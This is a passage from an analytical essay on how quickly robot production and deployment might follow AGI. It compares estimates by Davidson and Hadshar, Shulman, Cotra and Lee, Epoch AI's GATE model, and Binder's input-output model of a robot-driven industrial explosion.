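Their first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think running around the clock would more than make up for the cost of labor, and that better management by AI could make production two to four times faster. They conclude that the number of robots could double in a year or less.

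This probably overstates how easily production could grow. Factories also need mines, power stations and ports, which would have to expand too and often need more capital per dollar of output. Binder's input-output model is meant to include those industries.

Their second estimate is of how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

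That price assumes the robot maker can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in one year too, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost ten times higher. With T as the doubling time in years and f as the factory's share of the original cost, the break-even point in thousands of dollars is:

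240T = 100 × [(1 − f) + 10f/T]

If factories were free (f = 0), T would be five months. It would be about 13 months if factories made up a fifth of the cost, and about two years if they made up all of it. Davidson and Hadshar reach the same range of one to two years by rougher reasoning. They add that building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive. They also suggest that AI could replace the human planning and engineering that might make up half of a robot's cost, bringing the estimate back to about a year.

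They give this method less weight than the first, and its assumption about productivity is generous. If robots were half as productive per hour as an average worker, which is what UBTech's founder said of today's humanoids, each would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, even before the extra factory costs. Wages for physical work would also fall as robots multiplied, so later robots would earn less.

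Shulman makes the same point about factory costs, but he expects mass production and better technology to cancel out the tenfold increase. He therefore expects the number of robots to double in well under a year, and later in months. Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. In their appendix, they suggest that the first real-world doublings would take "a few years," although in the main text they give about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

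### Getting robots into workplaces

After robots are built, they still have to be put to work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long that would take. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

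Lee's main example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but that hasn't happened. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that repairs, the human labor the robots still need and thin profits have slowed their spread. He also points to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build enough of them and win approval in new places.

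Making a profit would be much less of a problem with a robot that could replace a factory worker. On Todd's assumptions, a $100,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $3.80 an hour, before maintenance, power and computing. But if it wore out after a month, it would cost about $137 an hour. Lee's worry about repairs is serious, because Musk named that kind of wear as something Tesla still had to rule out.

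Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks the main problem with both humanoids and driverless cars has been their limited intelligence. Lee himself says that Waymo's software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. AGI would probably solve those remaining cases faster. Approvals would still take time, but a warehouse owner doesn't need a city's permission to replace a forklift driver, so Waymo is a better guide to robots in streets, hospitals and homes than to robots in warehouses.

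AGI would also remove much of the work of fitting robots into a business. Today engineers often have to program a robot for one task and connect it to the company's software. Cotra expects a general AI to learn an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. In the warehouse, AGI could connect the robots to the stock system and plan a new aisle layout in days, but electricians would still have to install the chargers and the owner would have to wait for the safety inspector.

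Lee also expects people to keep doing the last 1% of many jobs, such as fixing a jam at a mine in Chile. That would delay full automation but hardly lengthen the lag.

Shulman thinks that even if some regulators are slow to allow robots, other countries would welcome them. He suggests that the United Arab Emirates, for example, might let companies build freely if doing so could raise incomes a hundredfold, and he thinks stricter countries would then feel pressure to follow. Companies could put factories wherever the rules are loosest, but care homes and building sites have to be where people live, so local rules could delay the use of robots there for much longer.

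## How do economic models treat the lag?

Two detailed models of AI automation, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, contain no robots. Both simulate how growing computing power lets AI take over more tasks, so neither shows how long the lag would last. They are more useful for estimating how much unautomated physical work would limit growth during the lag. Damon Binder's model includes robots, but it starts when robots can already do everything.

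### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model, published in a 2023 report by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. AI counts as able to automate a task if firms could profitably hand the task over within a year of making that a priority, and if there are enough chips to run all the copies of the AI they would need.

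Davidson's central guess is that reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as reaching 20%. In a simple version of the model, where AI doesn't speed up its own development, crossing that gap takes about eight years. In the full model, where AI helps with research and the economy grows faster, it takes about five years under Davidson's best guesses. He also ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the guide to the online version, gives a median of 3.6 years.

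These estimates cover how fast AI gets smarter, not how soon robots arrive. Still, Davidson defines a cognitive task unusually broadly, as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, that includes looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second, and excludes only the part that needs a body. AI that could do 100% of these tasks would be more capable than AGI as defined here, which only has to do remote work, and much of the software side of the capability delay would be over. But Davidson left training data out of the model, and Ken Goldberg thinks data is what robots lack most.

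The closest thing to robots in the model is capital, meaning machines and equipment. Davidson assumes that capital does a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AIs can take over. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold. This scenario resembles the start of the lag, when AI is plentiful but machines are scarce, but the estimate is probably too high. The model has no separate category for the physical part of a person's job, so once AI can do a plumber's thinking, the need for the plumber's hands no longer limits output. A smaller version of this problem affects Davidson's estimate that AI at the 20% mark could do about $10 trillion of work a year. He says in a footnote that this is a bit high because many tasks are partly physical.

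Davidson also left out any delay in deploying AI. As a result, the median doubling time of world output falls from 8.4 years when full automation is five years away to 0.7 years when it is one year away. He notes that leaving out deployment delays probably makes this growth unrealistically fast.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, guesses that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, even if its abilities made the same jump in three years. The post's reasons are that new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and firms would resist being replaced, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. This guess is tentative, because AI much smarter than people might find ways around these obstacles. The ten years cover the whole economy, and the post gives no separate figure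 for robots.

### How physical work would cap growth

Davidson's report also contains a simple formula for how much the tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest. If AI automates a share x of all tasks, output grows by a factor between these two values:

Lowest: 1/(1 − x)

Highest: 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how well one task can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson prefers a value of −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

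If AI takes over half of all tasks, the people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor. If the AIs match that increase on their own tasks, output doubles. If firms run far more AIs than that, only the human tasks limit production, and output can rise to eight times its original level, after which adding more AIs doesn't increase it.

The formula shows what would happen if AI did all remote work and people still did everything physical:

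| What is automated | Share of tasks | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by Epoch AI's task count | 34% | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Remote work, by wages | 46% | 1.9 times | 6.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| Remote work and half of physical work | 67% | 3 times | 28 times |

The 46% comes from an earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which Epoch AI cites. They found that Americans could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid about 46% of all wages. Wages are a better guide to economic value than a count of tasks, so the second row is probably more accurate than the first.

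During the lag, growth would slow as output neared its ceiling, and only robots could raise the ceiling much. Once robots did half of the physical work, the ceiling would be eight times as high as when they did none. Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people matches the lowest value from the same formula, with x at 95%. All these figures are generous because they assume that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks and that there are enough machines for everyone.

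Epoch AI's analysis of what would happen if AI automated only remote work uses nearly the same mathematics, but its results vary much more because it covers a wider range of elasticities. When the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of either remote or physical work limits output, while above 1, a great deal of one can make up for a lack of the other. The table below uses Epoch AI's formula and its assumption that half of the displaced office workers move into physical jobs. It shows the case where AI provides 100 times as much remote labor as today.

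| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | 1.9 times |
| 0.67 | Davidson's preferred setting | 2.6 times |
| 1 | Dividing line | 5.6 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers | 26 times |
| 10 | Epoch AI's optimistic case | 31 times |

Epoch AI chose 0.5 as a lower bound because food is hard to replace. The value of 4 comes from a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can stand in for unskilled ones. Most estimates were between 1 and 3, but researchers tended to publish the low ones, and correcting for that raised the figure. Epoch AI also fitted its formula to US data from the pandemic and got 12.9, which it says to take "with a huge grain of salt."

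The comparison with skilled workers is also weak, because some skilled workers, such as surgeons, can rarely work from home, while some jobs that don't require a degree, such as call-center work, can be done there. Those estimates also come from fairly small changes in the mix of workers, so they are a poor guide to what happens when one kind becomes 100 times as plentiful.

In the optimistic case, growth could exceed 25% a year for a decade, compared with about 7% in the pessimistic case. But the amount of physical labor would rise by only about a quarter in either case. Most of the extra output would have to come from products such as software, entertainment and advice, or from using the same physical labor better, so a country's measured income could rise greatly during the lag while it still had a shortage of houses.

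### GATE

Epoch AI's larger model, *GATE* (Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), does not distinguish remote work from physical work. It ranks every task in the economy on a single scale from 0 to 1 by how much computing power AI needs to do it. As developers train larger AI models, AI becomes able to do tasks higher on the scale, and at the top it can do all of them.

Once AI can do a task, firms can add "digital workers" to the people already doing it:

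Labor on a task = human workers + digital workers

Digital workers = computing power given to the task ÷ computing power each worker needs

A model that ranks tasks only by the computing power they require assumes that physical labor can be automated as soon as AI is capable enough, so it includes no lag for robots. In such a model, a digital bricklayer lays as many bricks as a human and needs only chips. The single scale also puts tasks in a misleading order. Mopping a floor may take less computing power than preparing a tax return, but it also requires a machine that can push a mop.

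Epoch AI's post announcing the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), acknowledged that AIs without bodies would probably need extra equipment such as robots to replace people in every task, and that ignoring this led to some unrealistic results. With the default settings, for instance, the world in the model immediately starts spending 20% of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI. If the model included the cost of robots, much of the payoff from that spending would arrive later, and there would be less reason to spend so much right away.

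Erdil and colleagues recognize that the difference between cognitive and manual tasks is probably important. They leave it out of their model because it would make the model much slower to solve, and because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or of how robots turn inputs into useful work. They also leave out training data shortages, which they say may matter most for physical tasks. These are reasonable choices for a first version, but they make the model least reliable on the work that would take longest to automate.

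Users can imitate a shortage of robots by changing some of GATE's settings, including ρ, the same measure of how well tasks substitute for each other that Davidson uses. The default is −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.61, and users can lower it to −5 so that the last unautomated tasks hold back the economy much more. A shortage of bricklayers then reduces output more, but it still ends as soon as there is enough computing power. The default is also weakly supported, because Erdil and colleagues took it from studies of how easily machinery replaces labor, not how easily one task replaces another.

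Another setting controls how much it costs to add machinery and buildings quickly:

Total cost = new capital + a × (new capital)² ÷ (2 × existing capital)

When *a* is set to its default of one year, doubling the world's capital stock in a year would cost 50% more than the new capital is worth. At the highest setting, two years, it would cost twice as much as the new capital is worth. This slows the growth of factories in general, but the model still lets AI do physical work such as bricklaying without a robot. Users can also prevent displaced workers from changing jobs, or raise the amount of computing power that full automation requires. Raising the computing requirement would delay the automation of programming and accounting along with plumbing, so it lengthens the wait for both AGI and robots.

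Running its model with various settings, Epoch AI found that growth could rise to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year for about a decade while AI was automating the economy. That estimate is too high in that the model assumes robots are free, but too low in that it leaves out technological progress outside AI. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI cautions that the results are not its forecasts and that the exact numbers are unreliable.

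### Binder's model of a robot economy

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and most of what they produced went into building more robots, factories and power stations. Suppose an economy made only machines, and each machine, including the new ones, could build 0.6 more a year after replacing its own worn-out parts. The number of machines would double in a little over a year.

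In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder does the same calculation for the whole US economy. The government's 2017 input-output tables cover 402 industries, of which he uses 398 and adds two more, for robots and computing. For each industry, he works out three things:

Output = materials and services used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment and buildings needed

He then looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate, g. The result is the same heavy-industry economy he used for his breakdown of labor. He assumes a robot costs $30,000 and, working nearly nonstop, replaces about four people.

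| Assumptions | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Factories also run at emergency capacity | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Construction takes time and mining gets harder | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People also consume some of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The doubling time here is for physical output, not GDP or the number of robots. It is similar to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots, although they used much simpler arithmetic. It hardly depends on labor costs because robots are a small part of what the economy would need. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, output would still double in just over two years at today's working hours. The doubling time would therefore still be short if robots worked half as fast as people.

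Running an economy on solar or nuclear power would slow its growth, because both need more equipment than fossil fuels do. In an August 2026 essay, Binder puts the doubling time in that case closer to two years than one.

### Getting there from today's economy

The US can't switch to this kind of growth immediately because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and a factory that makes breakfast cereal is little use for making machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the changeover with a simpler set of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides what to build in each one while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level.

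Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy. If new equipment could start work immediately, utilities would double in 4.3 years at today's working hours, or in 2.4 years at emergency capacity. The next doubling takes less than two years in both cases.

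Construction delays and consumption raise the faster figure. With an average delay of six months and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder's overall estimate for the first doubling is four to five years. This estimate assumes emergency capacity, so a country whose factories kept normal hours would take longer.

In Binder's model, robots multiply faster than power stations. At emergency capacity, the US would have about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder assumes that each robot does the work of four people, so 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people, or nearly half of the US workforce. He notes that his early numbers are broadly in line with Epoch AI's study of robot production, but Epoch AI's figures cover the whole world and his cover only the US, so the two agree less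 closely than they appear to.

### How far to trust it

Binder assumes full automation from the first day, so his model leaves out the capability delay. He also assumes that a single planner directs the economy and knows what is coming. In reality, investors would need time to believe that robots worked before paying for factories, and builders would still be learning to use the robots. Binder acknowledges both problems, but points out that firms would probably have started to automate before AGI arrived, giving the buildout a head start.

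Using 2017 methods makes the estimate conservative in one way, because engineers could redesign factories that no longer need to suit people. But it also hides shortages of particular parts. Nobody was mass-producing humanoid robots in 2017, so Binder models robot manufacturing as 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. That average doesn't separate out precision gearboxes, which Denain and Rivière found to be the tightest limit on production. A commenter on *Part 1* raised a similar concern about advanced chips, which have a complex supply chain and long lead times. Binder doubted that chips would delay production, but agreed that he could have missed the problem because they are part of a larger sector.

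High reinvestment matters less than one might expect, especially at first, when the economy can't make machine tools quickly enough to use much more money. At emergency capacity with no construction delays, the first doubling would take 3.8 years instead of 2.4 if the US reinvested only 30% of its output, about the same as now by Binder's measure. Reinvestment matters more later, when an economy that puts half its output into growth doubles every 20 months instead of every year.

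*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder. A reader who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. The objection is fair, because an input-output table can show that there is enough steel and electricity, but not whether anyone will choose to use them for an industrial explosion. Binder himself writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

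He argues that competition makes it likely, not just possible. If two countries started out equal and only one reinvested everything, it would have about twice the other's output after two years, so neither could safely hold back. That is a good reason to expect governments and firms to build quickly once robots can do the work, but it is a political argument, and the model's only contribution is an estimate of how large the advantage would be.
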